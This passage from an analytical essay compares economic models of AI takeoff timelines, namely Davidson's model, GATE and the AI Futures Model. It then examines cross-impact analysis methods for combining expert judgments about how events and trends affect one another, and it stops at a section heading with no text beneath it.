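One feedback loop starts when a larger training run produces AI that can do more of the tasks in software research. If AI automates half of the tasks, research input at least doubles, because human researchers can put twice as much effort into each of the others. Assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks of about 0.67, unlimited AI labour could raise research input at most eightfold, because the human tasks would still limit it. The extra research input speeds up algorithmic progress, which increases effective compute, and the next training run automates still more tasks. A shortage of physical compute for experiments can slow the loop, however many AI systems work on the research.

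In Davidson's model, crossing the gap took about twelve years with human investment alone and about five with feedback from AI automation of research and the wider economy. Across 10,000 runs with varying inputs, the median was about three years. The median date for full automation was 2043, ten years earlier than Biological Anchors gave with the same assumptions about the compute required. Davidson attributes about six years of that difference to help from early AI systems and about two to faster growth in spending.

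The simulations also included correlated uncertainties, so runs with fast growth in spending on software research usually had fast growth in spending on chip research too. Davidson suspects that these correlations were too strong, which would exaggerate the extreme outcomes.

The compute needed for full automation had the largest effect on the speed of takeoff, followed by the size of the gap. When Davidson lowered the median requirement from about 10^36 to 10^31 FLOP, the median date moved from 2043 to 2034.

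Even a model with good feedback loops can be badly wrong if it assumes the wrong growth rates. Davidson followed Cotra in assuming that algorithmic efficiency would double every two and a half years, or grow by 0.12 OOM a year. Epoch AI's current estimate is about eight times that rate. According to the AI Futures Project, updating the figures for compute and algorithms in Davidson's model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Correcting the inputs therefore moved the forecast by roughly a decade, whereas adding help from early AI systems moved it by six years.

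### GATE

In Davidson's model, investment grows at rates that Davidson chose and the user can change. Growth speeds up once AI can automate 6% of tasks, when investors "wake up". Davidson calls these assumptions hacky. *GATE* replaces them with a planner who divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips and research to make people as well off as possible over time. *GATE* therefore derives investment in AI, which rises when the expected benefits of automation justify it.

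Suppose researchers find a better algorithm. It makes every existing chip more useful, so effective compute rises immediately, whereas a better chip design improves only chips made afterward. The planner uses some of the extra effective compute for a larger training run, which lets AI perform more tasks. World output rises, and the planner spends part of the gain on more chips and research, which raises effective compute again.

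Several things slow this loop down. Expanding the stock of chips faster raises costs disproportionately, partly because a new chip factory takes around two years to build. Chips also lose about 30% of their value each year. As chips and algorithms approach physical or mathematical limits, their improvement slows towards zero. An optional part of the model makes the planner uncertain about how much compute is needed for automation, which can delay investment.

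GATE also lets inference compute substitute for training compute. An extra 1 to 2 orders of magnitude of inference compute can replace about 1 order of magnitude of training compute, up to a limit.

Epoch AI offers the GATE model mainly as a tool for comparing scenarios. The AI Futures Project reports that GATE predicts artificial general intelligence in 2034 under the model's median parameters.

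The FLOP gap has the most influence on how abruptly automation arrives. In GATE, automation begins to rise at some level of effective compute and then increases by the same amount with each further OOM until AI can do everything. At current trends of 0.7 OOM a year for training compute and 1.0 for algorithms, a gap of 4 OOM would take about two years and four months to cross, and a gap of 8 OOM nearly five years. Davidson considered anything from 1 to 8 OOM plausible.

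### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project starts from METR's time horizon trend instead of a guess about the compute needed for every human task. It argues against simply extending that trend because growth in compute and staff may slow, AI may speed up research, and each doubling of the horizon may become easier than the last.

The model first predicts when AI will reach a level called Automated Coder, at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It then predicts how quickly AI will match the best human researchers in research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. After that, AI can do all of the research.

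In the model, more effective compute allows AI to do a larger share of the coding. Researchers can then set up experiments faster, although they still need chips to run them. The number of experiments, multiplied by the quality of the research taste behind them, gives the research input R. The ideas equation turns R into algorithmic efficiency, which increases effective compute. This loop is more detailed than the one in GATE, but the model takes the growth of compute and staff as given, so a more capable AI system doesn't attract more investment.

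The team's revisions suggest how much individual interactions matter. Its previous model, from April 2025, predicted a slightly higher level of coding ability for January 2027 at its median settings, whereas the new one predicted it for December 2031. The team's views changed more because of the changes to the model than because of new evidence. The team attributes about two of the five years to a smaller effect of AI on research before that level is reached. The old model had assumed that a lasting doubling of research effort would produce a lasting doubling of growth, which is inconsistent with the ideas equation. Adding experiment compute as an input accounted for roughly another year, and slower assumed growth in compute and staff for another. Changes in other parameters made up the rest.

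New evidence soon made the forecast earlier. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimates of how long the time horizon takes to double. Kokotajlo had also lowered his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one.

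The date of Automated Coder depends heavily on the assumed shape of the time-horizon trend. In December 2025, Kokotajlo replaced a shrinking doubling time with a constant one, and the date moved five years later, to 2034. With a constant doubling time of about four months, the date was 2030. For the period after Automated Coder, the most important difference between Kokotajlo and Lifland is how fast they expect research taste to improve, according to the AI Futures Project. In the December version, with Lifland's settings, improvements in taste alone made each doubling of research speed faster than the last in 38% of simulations. In the median case, each doubling took 20% longer than the last.

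By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had added two other ways of estimating when Automated Coder would arrive, based on company revenue and on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In a simple version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was then 2×, that the part above 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to 20×. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives spring 2028. If uplift were only 1.04×, which Kokotajlo treats as a lower bound, the same calculation would give nearly four years.

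All three methods gave similar dates, and the simple uplift calculation gave results close to those of the full model. This is some evidence for the dates, but the same few people chose the inputs for each method. They say they tried not to look at the results while choosing, but that they may still have been biased towards their earlier views.

The similarity also suggests that feedback adds little to the forecast before Automated Coder, at least over a couple of years. Extending a recent trend does nearly as well. Feedback matters much more afterwards, when AI does most of the research and no past trend applies.

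### How far to trust the models

Many of the parameters have little data behind them, especially the FLOP gap. Davidson estimated it partly from how language models improve with scale and partly from how intelligence varies with brain size in humans and other animals, and describes the evidence as weak. The AI Futures Project says that only some of its parameter values come from data and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

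One argument for deriving the interactions from an economic model is that forecasters who don't use a model make the same guesses in their heads, where nobody can inspect them. With an explicit model, readers can replace a value they disagree with and see whether the forecast changes. This is a good argument against relying on unaided intuition, but a weaker one against extrapolation, because extending the uplift trend requires three guesses and the full model requires many more.

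The choice of equations can matter as much as the choice of numbers. Suppose a user of Davidson's model decides that full automation needs 10^39 FLOP instead of 10^36, but still thinks that 20% automation needs 10^32. The user has changed only their view of the hardest tasks, but the model's code spaces all the thresholds in proportion to the FLOP gap between 20% and full automation. The compute needed for 5% automation therefore falls by a factor of about 12, and investment starts to grow faster about two and a half years earlier. Few users would expect harder tasks at the top to make automation start sooner, though one could argue that if the hard tasks vary widely in difficulty, the easy ones probably do too.

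The elasticity of substitution does not always matter this much. METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* considers researchers who now produce about eight times as much code. If coding and other work are complements, the researchers will have moved time away from coding, so AI must have made each hour of coding more than eight times as productive, but the extra code is worth less. If coding and other work are substitutes, both effects reverse. In either case the two effects almost cancel, so the researchers' overall speed-up stays near 2.8× for a wide range of elasticities. An observed result can therefore limit how much an unknown parameter matters. The elasticity matters far more in a forecast of what happens with a thousand times as much AI labour, which nobody has observed.

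All three models also reduce algorithmic progress to a single number. *GATE* acknowledges that this mixes methods that make existing tasks cheaper with methods that make new tasks possible, and that AI could therefore reach important levels of automation earlier or later than the model predicts. Leaving out data could make the forecasts too optimistic. Epoch AI responds that few other factors predict AI progress as well as compute adjusted for better algorithms. GATE also leaves out AI's effect on research in other fields, which could make its economic forecasts too cautious. Including it would often produce growth too explosive for the model to handle.

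Independent checks are rare. Sarma and colleagues call for outsiders to challenge the core assumptions of compute-centric models, publish sensitivity analyses and compare predictions with outcomes, as climate modellers and macroeconomists do. Comparing the existing models with one another is a poor substitute, because they are closely related and might agree on a date only because they share a mistake. Epoch AI programmed Davidson's model before building GATE, which takes its FLOP gap from Davidson. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave Davidson feedback before doing their own modelling.

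The AI Futures Project grades its earlier predictions, and its mid-2026 review found that events were moving at roughly 70–90% of the pace in its scenario *AI 2027*. This comparison is a useful check on the general speed of progress, but many different sets of interactions could produce the same speed.

The modellers adjust the model's output using their own judgment. In December 2025 Lifland moved the model's median for Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and data shortages. Davidson kept the three-year median for takeoff but gave more probability to a takeoff of less than a year, in case capabilities jump suddenly.

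Some of the most important influences on the trends are outside the equations. Since mid-2026 the AI Futures Project has stated that its forecasts apply only if AI develops as fast as technically feasible, without governments slowing it down. A war over Taiwan or a ban on large training runs would change compute, investment and research at once. A user could enter lower growth rates to represent such an event, but would first need to judge how likely it is and how much it would change each trend.

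## The case for asking experts how events affect one another

Cross-impact analysis deals with events that economic models leave out, such as a war over Taiwan or a ban on large training runs. Experts estimate the probability of each event and how it would change the probabilities of the others. A computer program then calculates the joint result.

### From a card game to a computer program

Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed the cross-impact method in 1966. They wanted to know whether a forecast could be based on people's ideas about how future events might interact (Gordon, 1994).

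Their first application was a game called *Future*, which the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company gave away as a promotional gift. Each card described one future event and its probability, which Gordon and Helmer had set largely by their own judgment. A player rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether the event happened. If it did, the player turned the card over and read how the event affected others. For example, it might make event 12 more likely by 10 percent and event 53 less likely by 15 percent, with a brief reason for each. By the end, the cards were sorted into events that had happened and events that hadn't. Players could also invest in an event they wanted, though sometimes the best strategy was to invest in a different event that would make the desired one more likely.

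In 1968 Gordon and a colleague named Hayward programmed the approach at the University of California, Los Angeles. They expressed each effect as a number from −10 to +10. The program took the events in random order, decided by chance whether each one happened, and adjusted the probabilities of the events it affected. It repeated this process many times, and the share of runs in which an event happened became that event's new probability. This kind of repeated random calculation is called a Monte Carlo simulation.

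### What experts may know that past data can't show

Past data can't show how a worldwide ban on large training runs would affect investment in chips, because there has never been such a ban. *Probabilistic Logics in Foresight*, a dissertation on modelling expert knowledge, points out that long-range planners have to allow for developments that don't yet exist in their future form, or at all. But a lawyer who drafts export rules, or a buyer who has lived through a chip shortage, may know a lot about how companies would react to a ban.

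Experts might also help where data exist but fit several explanations. For example, compute and algorithmic efficiency have grown in parallel, and someone who has watched research teams wait months for chips has some evidence about whether one drives the other, though only from those teams.

Models made of equations tend to leave out events. In *Cross-Impact Gaming Applied to Global Resources*, Helmer criticized system dynamics, a method that simulates linked trends such as population and resource use, for being deterministic and for considering only how trends affect one another. Davidson's takeoff model isn't deterministic, because its inputs vary from run to run, but it also considers only trends.

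Advocates also value the matrix because every cell needs an answer. Experts therefore have to consider effects they might otherwise overlook, and a reader who disagrees can point to a particular number. Gordon adds that the method draws attention to chains of causes, in which one event affects a second, which affects a third.

Finally, people may be better at supplying the pieces of a forecast than at combining them. Schindler's thesis for the US Naval Postgraduate School, *Development and Evaluation of Cross-Impact Analysis as a Crisis Decision-Aid* (1979), cites a review of research on how people process information. The review found that unaided judgments in complex decisions are often less accurate than formal rules, and that people usually rely on only a few pieces of information. These findings are a good reason to let a program combine experts' judgments, but they don't show that the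 judgments themselves are accurate. Gordon concedes that the method rests on the unproved assumption that judgments of conditional probability are, at least in some applications, more accurate than direct judgments of each event.

### Choosing the events and their initial probabilities

Gordon's 1994 procedure starts with a list of events, usually between 10 and 40, which the organisers draw from published work and interviews. The choice of events matters because the analysis excludes any influence that isn't on the list.

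One of Gordon's examples is about the chemical industry up to 2000. Experts might give a probability of 0.20 that governments intervene more in innovation, 0.25 that computer calculations replace much laboratory research, and 0.20 that companies get declining returns from conventional research.

Experts can give these initial probabilities as though none of the other events had happened, and the influence of those events is then added through the matrix. Or they can give their actual forecasts, which already allow for the other events. The organisers have to make clear which they want, because if an expert has already allowed for a chip shortage and the program adjusts for it again, the shortage is counted twice.

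Organisers often ask experts for actual forecasts, and the simulation should then return roughly the numbers the experts put in. Gordon attributes any difference to inconsistent judgments and to leaving out combinations of three or more events. Used this way, cross-impact analysis doesn't produce a new forecast by itself. It can improve a forecast if experts change their minds while filling in the matrix, and it can show what would follow if one event became certain.

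### Limits on each answer

An expert fills in a cell by estimating the new probability of event A if event B occurs, written P(A|B).

When the initial probabilities are actual forecasts, they limit the possible answers. Suppose P(A) is 0.50 and P(B) is 0.60. Out of 100 possible futures, A happens in 50 and B in 60. Those numbers add up to 110, so the two events must happen together in at least 10 futures, and they can't happen together in more than 50. Among the 60 futures with B, then, A happens in at least 10 and at most 50. P(A|B) must lie between 0.17 and 0.83. In general,

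(P(A) + P(B) − 1) / P(B) ≤ P(A|B) ≤ P(A) / P(B),

with 0 and 1 as the outer limits.

An expert who answers 0.95 has made inconsistent judgments and needs to change either that answer or an initial probability. If B made A certain, for example, P(A) would have to be at least 0.60. Gordon thinks that what experts learn from these corrections is one of the main benefits of the exercise.

### Converting probabilities to odds

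The program also needs a rule for combining several effects on the same event. Gordon converts each probability to odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If an effect raises an event's probability from 0.25 to 0.60, the odds rise from 0.33 to 1.50, so the program records the effect as a multiplication by 4.5.

If two events each have this effect on a third and both happen, the third event's odds become 1/3 × 4.5 × 4.5, or 6.75, which is a probability of 0.87. If the program instead multiplied the probability by 2.4 each time, the result would be an impossible probability of 1.44.

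An event that fails to happen can also change the others. The program calculates this effect from the formula

P(A) = P(B) × P(A|B) + P(not B) × P(A|not B).

If P(A) = 0.25, P(B) = 0.40 and P(A|B) = 0.60, the probability of A when B doesn't happen is 0.017. An expert who gives the moderate-looking answer of 0.60 has therefore implied that A is almost impossible without B. The answer is consistent with the other two probabilities, which allow a maximum of 0.625, but many experts probably wouldn't intend such a strong claim.

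### Running the matrix and testing policies

The simulation works much like the 1968 program. It picks an event at random, determines by chance whether the event happens, and multiplies the odds of the other events accordingly. One play ends when it has done this for every event. After many plays, it reports how often each event happened.

Users can then change one uncertain judgment and run the matrix again. If the results barely change, refining that judgment isn't worth much more effort. To test a policy, users can change the probabilities of the events it would directly affect, or add a new event, and compare the results with the original run.

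In the matrix for the chemical example, more government intervention raises the probability of declining research returns from 0.20 to 0.40. But when Gordon made intervention certain and ran the matrix, the probability rose only to 0.29.

The random order probably explains the difference. In about half of the plays, the program reaches the intervention only after determining whether returns decline, too late for the intervention to affect them. The result should therefore be near 0.30, the average of 0.20 and 0.40. Gordon reports two such tests, each with results for four other events, and all eight results are within 0.01 of the corresponding average. To model a government intervening at the start of the period, the program should determine that event first, which would give a result close to 0.40. The published procedure therefore roughly halves the direct effect of an early policy.

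### Judgments that break Bayes' rule

Gordon also gives a matrix for four unnamed events. Each row shows one event's new probability if one of the others occurs.

| Probability of | Initially | If event 1 occurs | If event 2 occurs | If event 3 occurs | If event 4 occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event 1 | 0.25 | – | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Event 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | – | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Event 3 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 | – | 0.55 |
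| Event 4 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.60 | – |

All twelve judgments lie within the limits, but conditional probabilities must also meet a stricter condition. The chance that events 1 and 2 both happen equals P(1|2) × P(2), and it also equals P(2|1) × P(1). Bayes' rule follows from this equality. Here the first product is 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24 and the second is 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.125, so the judgments are inconsistent. If P(1) and P(2) stay the same, the 0.60 can be right only if P(2|1) is 0.96 instead of 0.50.

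All six pairs of events in the matrix break the rule, and in three of them the two effects even have opposite signs. For example, event 1 raises the probability of event 3 from 0.75 to 0.85, while event 3 lowers the probability of event 1 from 0.25 to 0.15. Conditional probabilities can't do this, because if learning that B happens raises the probability of A, learning that A happens must raise the probability of B.

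The problem may not show up in the final probabilities. Suppose the simulation includes only events 1 and 2. It returns their initial probabilities, 0.25 and 0.40, whichever event it decides first. But both events happen in 24% of plays if it decides event 2 first, and in 12.5% if it decides event 1 first. Choosing the order at random gives about 18%, which agrees with neither pair of judgments. A forecaster who wants the chance that a chip shortage and a funding collapse both happen would be relying on a number like this.

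### Conditional probabilities or causal effects

Sensible experts can give answers that break Bayes' rule. In the chemical example, declining returns on conventional research raise the probability that computers take over much of the research from 0.25 to 0.50, while a computer takeover lowers the probability of declining returns from 0.20 to 0.05. Both judgments are reasonable as statements about causes, because companies that get less from their laboratories have a reason to switch to computers, and companies that have switched depend less on their laboratories. But the judgments are inconsistent as conditional probabilities, because the first implies a 10% chance that both events happen and the second implies a chance of about 1%.

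In the 1970s the method's developers disagreed about which of these the entries should be. *The Delphi Method* (Linstone and Turoff, 1975), a collection on gathering expert opinion through repeated questionnaires, included two rival models. Its index lists Norman Dalkey's as Bayesian and Murray Turoff's as non-Bayesian.

Dalkey treated the entries as conditional probabilities and looked for ways to resolve inconsistencies among them. Jackson and Lawton (1976), in *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis*, set out the requirements that a set of probabilities must meet and expressed misgivings about practice at the time. They also gave bounds on the probability that several events all happen or that none do, and suggested that these bounds could replace the Monte Carlo runs.

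Checking each pair of events isn't enough to ensure that such requirements are met. Suppose three events each have a probability of 0.5, which falls to 0.1 if either of the others occurs. Every pair satisfies Bayes' rule and stays within the limits. But out of 100 possible futures, each event would happen in 50 and each pair would happen together in only 5. At least one of the three events would then have to happen in at least 135 of the 100 futures, which is impossible.

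Turoff and Helmer favoured the causal reading, in which an entry describes what one event would do to another, so the effect of A on B need not determine the effect of B on A. Turoff's method, which Schindler labels "assumed consistency", takes the experts' answers as they stand and converts each one into an impact using a formula from physics, the Fermi-Dirac distribution. *Major Extension to Cross-Impact Analysis* (Turoff and Bañuls, 2011) later described this conversion. The method adds these impacts to the logarithm of the odds, which is equivalent to multiplying the odds, as Gordon does.

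Supporters of the causal reading can answer the objection from Bayes' rule by pointing to the order of events. In Gordon's four-event matrix, 0.60 would be the chance that event 1 follows once event 2 has happened, and 0.50 the chance that event 2 follows once event 1 has happened. These judgments concern different futures, so the two products needn't match. Let x be the probability that event 2 happens without event 1 having happened before it, and y the probability that event 1 happens without event 2 having happened before it. Then

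x + 0.50y = 0.40 and y + 0.60x = 0.25,

which gives x = 0.393 and y = 0.014. All four of the experts' numbers can therefore be right, provided that event 1 almost never comes first. Gordon's program, however, decides event 1 first in half of its plays, so it doesn't fit the causal reading well either.

Those who prefer conditional probabilities can reply that this solution uses only ordinary probability and includes the order in each event's description. Amara (1972), in *A Note on Cross-impact Analysis*, had already proposed a calculus for events that depend on their sequence. On this view, forecasters can account for timing within the rules of probability by defining the events more carefully.

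Salo, Tosoni and colleagues (2022) argue in *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that versions of cross-impact analysis that don't use probabilities are problematic for assessing risk. Risk assessors usually want an estimate that may be too high but won't be too low, and impact scores with no probabilistic meaning can't guarantee that.

Forecasters and policymakers probably need different entries. A record training run at one company is evidence that investors are enthusiastic about AI, which raises the probability of record runs at other companies. A forecaster should enter that conditional probability, because it shows how the uncertainties are correlated. But if a government paid for the first run, investors might be no more enthusiastic than before, and the other companies might build nothing extra. Anyone testing that policy needs the causal effect of the first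 run on the others.

Gordon's procedure mixes conditional probabilities with causal effects. Its limits on each answer and its calculation for events that don't happen treat the answers as conditional probabilities, while its policy tests treat them as causal effects. According to Swain, Halverson and colleagues, the cells in quantitative studies usually contain conditional probabilities. Experts who are asked only "If event B occurs, what is the new probability of event A?" could reasonably answer in either sense, and a panel's average might combine both. Someone forecasting AI would have to choose one meaning before asking experts to fill in the cells.

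### The number of judgments

A matrix of n events needs n² − n judgments, in addition to the initial probabilities. Gordon calls the work tedious and warns that respondents may well fall asleep before they finish. At one minute per judgment, ten events (90 judgments) would take an hour and a half, and forty events (1,560 judgments) would take 26 hours.

The workload also depends on what the entries mean. If they are conditional probabilities, experts need to judge only one direction for each pair, because Bayes' rule gives the other. That reduces the totals to 45 and 780, though asking for both directions can reveal mistakes. If the entries are causal effects, experts have to judge both directions. They should arguably also judge the effect of each event not happening, because Gordon's formula for calculating that effect assumes the entries are conditional probabilities. The totals would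 then be 180 and 3,120.

Asking a group doesn't necessarily make the answers more reliable. In an experiment included in Linstone and Turoff's collection, Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer asked participants to rate goals for a transport project, then showed them the group's ratings, which the researchers had falsified for one goal. Some participants moved towards the false average in the next round, and most of the shift disappeared once they saw genuine ratings again. The experiment concerned preferences, so it is only indirect evidence about probability estimates, but experts filling in a long matrix may be at least as willing to follow the group.

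Even a complete matrix covers only pairs of events, so using it means assuming that one event multiplies another's odds by the same amount whatever else has happened. Asking how every pair of events would jointly affect each remaining event would add 360 judgments for ten events and 29,640 for forty.

This omission matters for AI, where a new design such as the transformer can bring a larger gain in bigger training runs. An expert could enter how much a new design would raise the chance of some capability, and how much a very large training run would, but the matrix has no cell for the judgment that the design helps most when the run is large.

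A matrix of four events needs only 12 judgments, which a panel could complete in an afternoon. But compute, algorithmic efficiency, data and investment are quantities that grow, and the original method accepts only events that happen or don't. A forecaster could turn a trend into an event by asking whether training compute will grow by less than 3× a year until 2030. The matrix would then treat growth of 2.9× a year and no growth as the same event.

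## Cross-impact methods for trends and scenarios, and their use on AI

Since the 1970s, developers of cross-impact analysis have proposed versions that accept trends or factors with several possible states, rather than only yes-or-no events. Not all of these versions produce probabilities.

### KSIM: trends that push one another

In 1972 Julius Kane published KSIM, a cross-impact simulation for trends. The user places each variable on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is its maximum, and enters how strongly each variable raises or lowers each of the others. A variable can also affect itself. In Kane's transport example, car use started at 0.8 and the cost of driving at 0.2, and the user entered plus and minus signs, which the program converted to whole numbers.

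At each time step Δt, the program raises every variable x to a power:

new x = x^P, where P = (1 + Δt × N) / (1 + Δt × S).

S is the sum of the upward pushes on x and N is the sum of the downward pushes. Each push is the matrix entry multiplied by the current value of the variable that exerts it. If the upward pushes are stronger, P is below 1, and raising a fraction to a power below 1 makes it larger.

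Suppose algorithmic efficiency, measured in orders of magnitude, is at 0.4 of its maximum. Compute is at 0.5 and pushes it up with a strength of 2, while a shortage of data is at 0.3 and pushes it down with a strength of 1. Then S is 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 and N is 1 × 0.3 = 0.3. For a time step of 0.1, P is 1.03/1.10, or 0.936, and algorithmic efficiency rises to 0.4^0.936, or 0.424. If compute were at 0.25 instead, it would rise to 0.407, so halving compute reduces the gain by about 70%.

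The same pushes have less effect near the limits, so a variable at 0.9 would rise only to 0.906. Under steady upward pressure, a KSIM variable therefore follows an S-shaped curve and never passes its maximum. As in the ideas equation, the level of one variable affects the growth of another, so algorithmic efficiency would keep rising even if compute stopped growing at 0.5.

KSIM seems to suit the four trends, but it needs a maximum for each. A maximum is easy to set for the share of households with a car and very hard to set for algorithmic efficiency. Suppose efficiency is now 4 OOM above its starting level. If the maximum is 10 OOM, the variable is 0.4, and the step above adds 0.24 OOM. If the maximum is 20 OOM, the variable is 0.2, and the same matrix adds 0.43 OOM. Changing the assumed maximum therefore nearly doubles the growth forecast for the next step. The user could adjust the matrix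 entries to match recent growth, but later forecasts would still depend on which maximum was chosen.

KSIM originally covered only trends. Lipinski and Tydeman (1979), in *Cross-impact analysis*, extended it to include events as well.

### Events that interrupt a simulation

Probabilistic system dynamics, which Gordon and John Stover worked on in the 1970s, adds events to an ordinary simulation model. Chen (1976), in *On the Choice and Linkage of Large Scale Forecasting Models*, describes it as assigning subjective probabilities to uncertain parameters and to events that would change the model's parameters or structure.

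For example, a model might have training compute growing by 0.7 OOM a year, with some chance each year of a chip shortage that halves this rate. Over four years, a run without a shortage gains 2.8 OOM, while one with a shortage in the last two years gains 2.1. The modeller could also have the trend affect the event, by making a shortage more likely as the largest training runs use up more of the world's chips.

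This is probably the most useful of the older versions for AI, because it could add outside events to economic models such as Davidson's and *GATE*. Experts could estimate the probability of a war over Taiwan and its effect on chip production, and the model's equations could then be used to calculate the effects on algorithms and investment. That would require far fewer judgments than a full matrix.

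Chen cautions that linked models should rest on compatible kinds of evidence. A growth rate measured over ten years is very different evidence from a guess about a war, and the final distribution doesn't show which of them made it wide. A forecaster can find out by running the model with and without the war.

### Cross-impact balances

Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart dropped probabilities altogether. He explains in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (2009) that critics had considered expert judgments too weak a basis for complex quantitative calculations. In cross-impact balance analysis, which dates from 2001 and which he described in detail in 2006, experts judge only how strongly one state of affairs favours another.

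The user chooses a set of factors and lists a few possible states for each. Experts then score how each state of one factor would promote or hinder each state of another, usually with a whole number from −3 to +3. A scenario assigns one state to each factor. To test it, the user adds up the scores that each possible state of a factor receives from the assumed states of the other factors. The scenario is consistent if every factor's assumed state has the highest total for that factor or ties for it.

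This invented example has three factors, each with two states. The table shows the scores for each factor's faster-growing state. The slower state gets the same score with the opposite sign.

| Assumed state | Investment rises | Compute grows fast | Algorithms improve fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment rises | – | +2 | +1 |
| Investment stays flat | – | −2 | −1 |
| Compute grows fast | +1 | – | +2 |
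| Compute grows slowly | −1 | – | −2 |
| Algorithms improve fast | +2 | 0 | – |
| Algorithms improve slowly | −2 | 0 | – |

One scenario assumes that investment rises and compute grows fast, but algorithms improve slowly. Fast algorithmic progress scores 1 + 2 = 3 and slow progress scores −3, so the assumption of slow progress fails. Rising investment scores 1 − 2 = −1 and flat investment scores +1, so the assumption of rising investment fails too. Only two of the eight possible scenarios pass the test: the one in which all three factors grow fast and the one in which none does.

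The test can rule out a large share of the combinations. In Weimer-Jehle's example, five acquaintances influence one another's opinions, and each can agree, disagree or be indifferent. Only 2 of the 243 combinations of opinions are consistent.

In the AI example, the method gives no reason to think either of the two surviving scenarios is more likely. It also can't distinguish between some views that differ in important ways. Someone who thinks compute has no effect on algorithms would replace the +2 and −2 in the last column with zeros, and the same two scenarios would pass. Yet in the earlier chip shortage example, that assumption changed effective compute after four years by a factor of 100.

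If those two scores were reversed, they would mean that scarce compute pushes researchers to find efficient methods, and no scenario would pass. Adjusting one factor at a time would then produce a repeating cycle in which fast compute growth slows algorithmic progress, investment falls, compute growth slows, algorithms improve, and investment returns. A forecaster could read this as a boom-and-bust cycle, but would have no scenarios to list. According to Ross (2026), in *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, Salo and colleagues criticised consistency tests partly because they can leave few scenarios or none.

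### Why the weights are not probabilities

Users of cross-impact balances can give each consistent scenario a weight that looks like a probability. They start from an inconsistent scenario, move factors to their highest-scoring states, and repeat until nothing changes. A consistent scenario's weight is the number of starting scenarios that lead to it, including itself.

Weimer-Jehle notes that the rule for changing the factors can change the scenarios' weights but not which scenarios are consistent. In the AI example, if the user changes only the most inconsistent factor at each step, four of the eight starting points lead to fast growth and four to slow growth. If the user changes all the inconsistent factors at once, each consistent scenario can be reached only by starting there, and the other six combinations cycle forever.

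Zhao (2023), in *An approach to extend Cross-Impact Balance method in multiple timespans*, nevertheless uses the weights to forecast a path. Experts fill in one matrix for each period, and the user links the highest-weight scenarios into a chain, which Zhao calls the most probable path. Zhao notes that if the matrix is symmetric, a very good and a very bad scenario have equal weights, and the chain may jump from one to the other between periods. To address this, Zhao multiplies the weights by values that the researchers choose to suit their purpose, which makes the adjusted weights even less like probabilities.

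Ross's version also runs through several periods, with random shocks, and counts how often each state occurs. Ross is more careful in interpreting the resulting shares, describing them as frequencies across runs, not scenario probabilities. Ross calls the method structured expert judgment for exploration and stress-testing. Its workings have not been checked against data.

Ross's version can draw the matrix's scores at random from a range, so it is useful when people disagree about one link. A forecaster unsure whether compute drives algorithms could run the AI example with many values for that link and see which outcomes appear only at some of those values.

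### Probabilities for whole scenarios

Other researchers kept the probabilities and tried to make them consistent. Duperrin and Godet's SMIC-74 method assigns a probability to every combination of events (16 combinations for four events, 1,024 for ten). It picks the set of probabilities closest to the experts' answers. Mitchell and Tydeman objected that many sets could fit equally well, so that the ranking of scenarios wasn't unique.

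Salo and colleagues (2022) address this problem well by treating each judgment as a constraint on the probabilities of all the scenarios together. They then calculate the lowest and highest risk that the constraints allow, which gives the user a range instead of one arbitrary solution.

For example, suppose experts give a probability of 0.6 each to investment rising, compute growing fast and algorithms improving fast. If the three were independent, the probability of all three would be 0.22. If the experts don't assume independence and add only that investment has a 0.8 chance of rising if compute grows fast, the probability of all three could be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.48. If they also give algorithms a 0.8 chance of improving fast when compute grows fast, the range narrows to between 0.36 and 0.48.

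So just two judgments about interactions, if they are right, are enough to show that assuming independence gives much too low an estimate. The range also shows how much the experts' answers leave undetermined. If those answers contradict one another, no set of probabilities satisfies all the constraints, and someone has to revise an answer.

For forecasting, I generally prefer cross-impact methods that use probabilities over cross-impact balances, which use scores such as +2. Experts may find a score easier to give than a probability, but a forecaster can't later check a score against what happened.

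### Proposals and scenarios for AI

Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, review ten techniques that such companies could borrow from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide variety of cognitive tasks. They "strongly recommend" the Delphi technique of repeated questionnaires, but only "encourage" companies to use cross-impact analysis before important decisions, such as releasing a new model.

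In Koessler and Schuett's main example, which concerns competition, a company would list events such as rivals' model releases, new funding rounds and the founding of new AI companies. Once experts had filled in the matrix, the company could test how releasing its own model would affect the other events. Koessler and Schuett suggest starting with staff and existing software, and asking for probabilities instead of scores from −3 to 3. They warn that a full exercise can take several months, and that the usual simulations may miss catastrophes because they concentrate on likely scenarios.

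The proposal has the same ambiguity as Gordon's procedure. Koessler and Schuett say that cross-impact analysis establishes correlations, while causal mapping deals with causes. But a company testing its own release needs to know the causal effects.

The same review describes two applications. Kim and colleagues (2016) studied the technologies needed for humanoid robots and found some of them much more closely correlated than others. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2023) used cross-impact analysis to build scenarios of AI's place in the world, which fall into four clusters:

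- slow progress, with AI spreading widely among protectionist and isolated countries;
- moderate progress, with power passing from states to several leading AI companies;
- moderate progress, with many systems of low capability spread across the economy;
- fast, centralised progress that begins in a non-Western country.

The scenarios are useful for planning because each cluster carries different risks. Using them in a capability forecast would still require estimating how likely each cluster is and defining "fast" in orders of magnitude per year.

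### A language model as the expert panel

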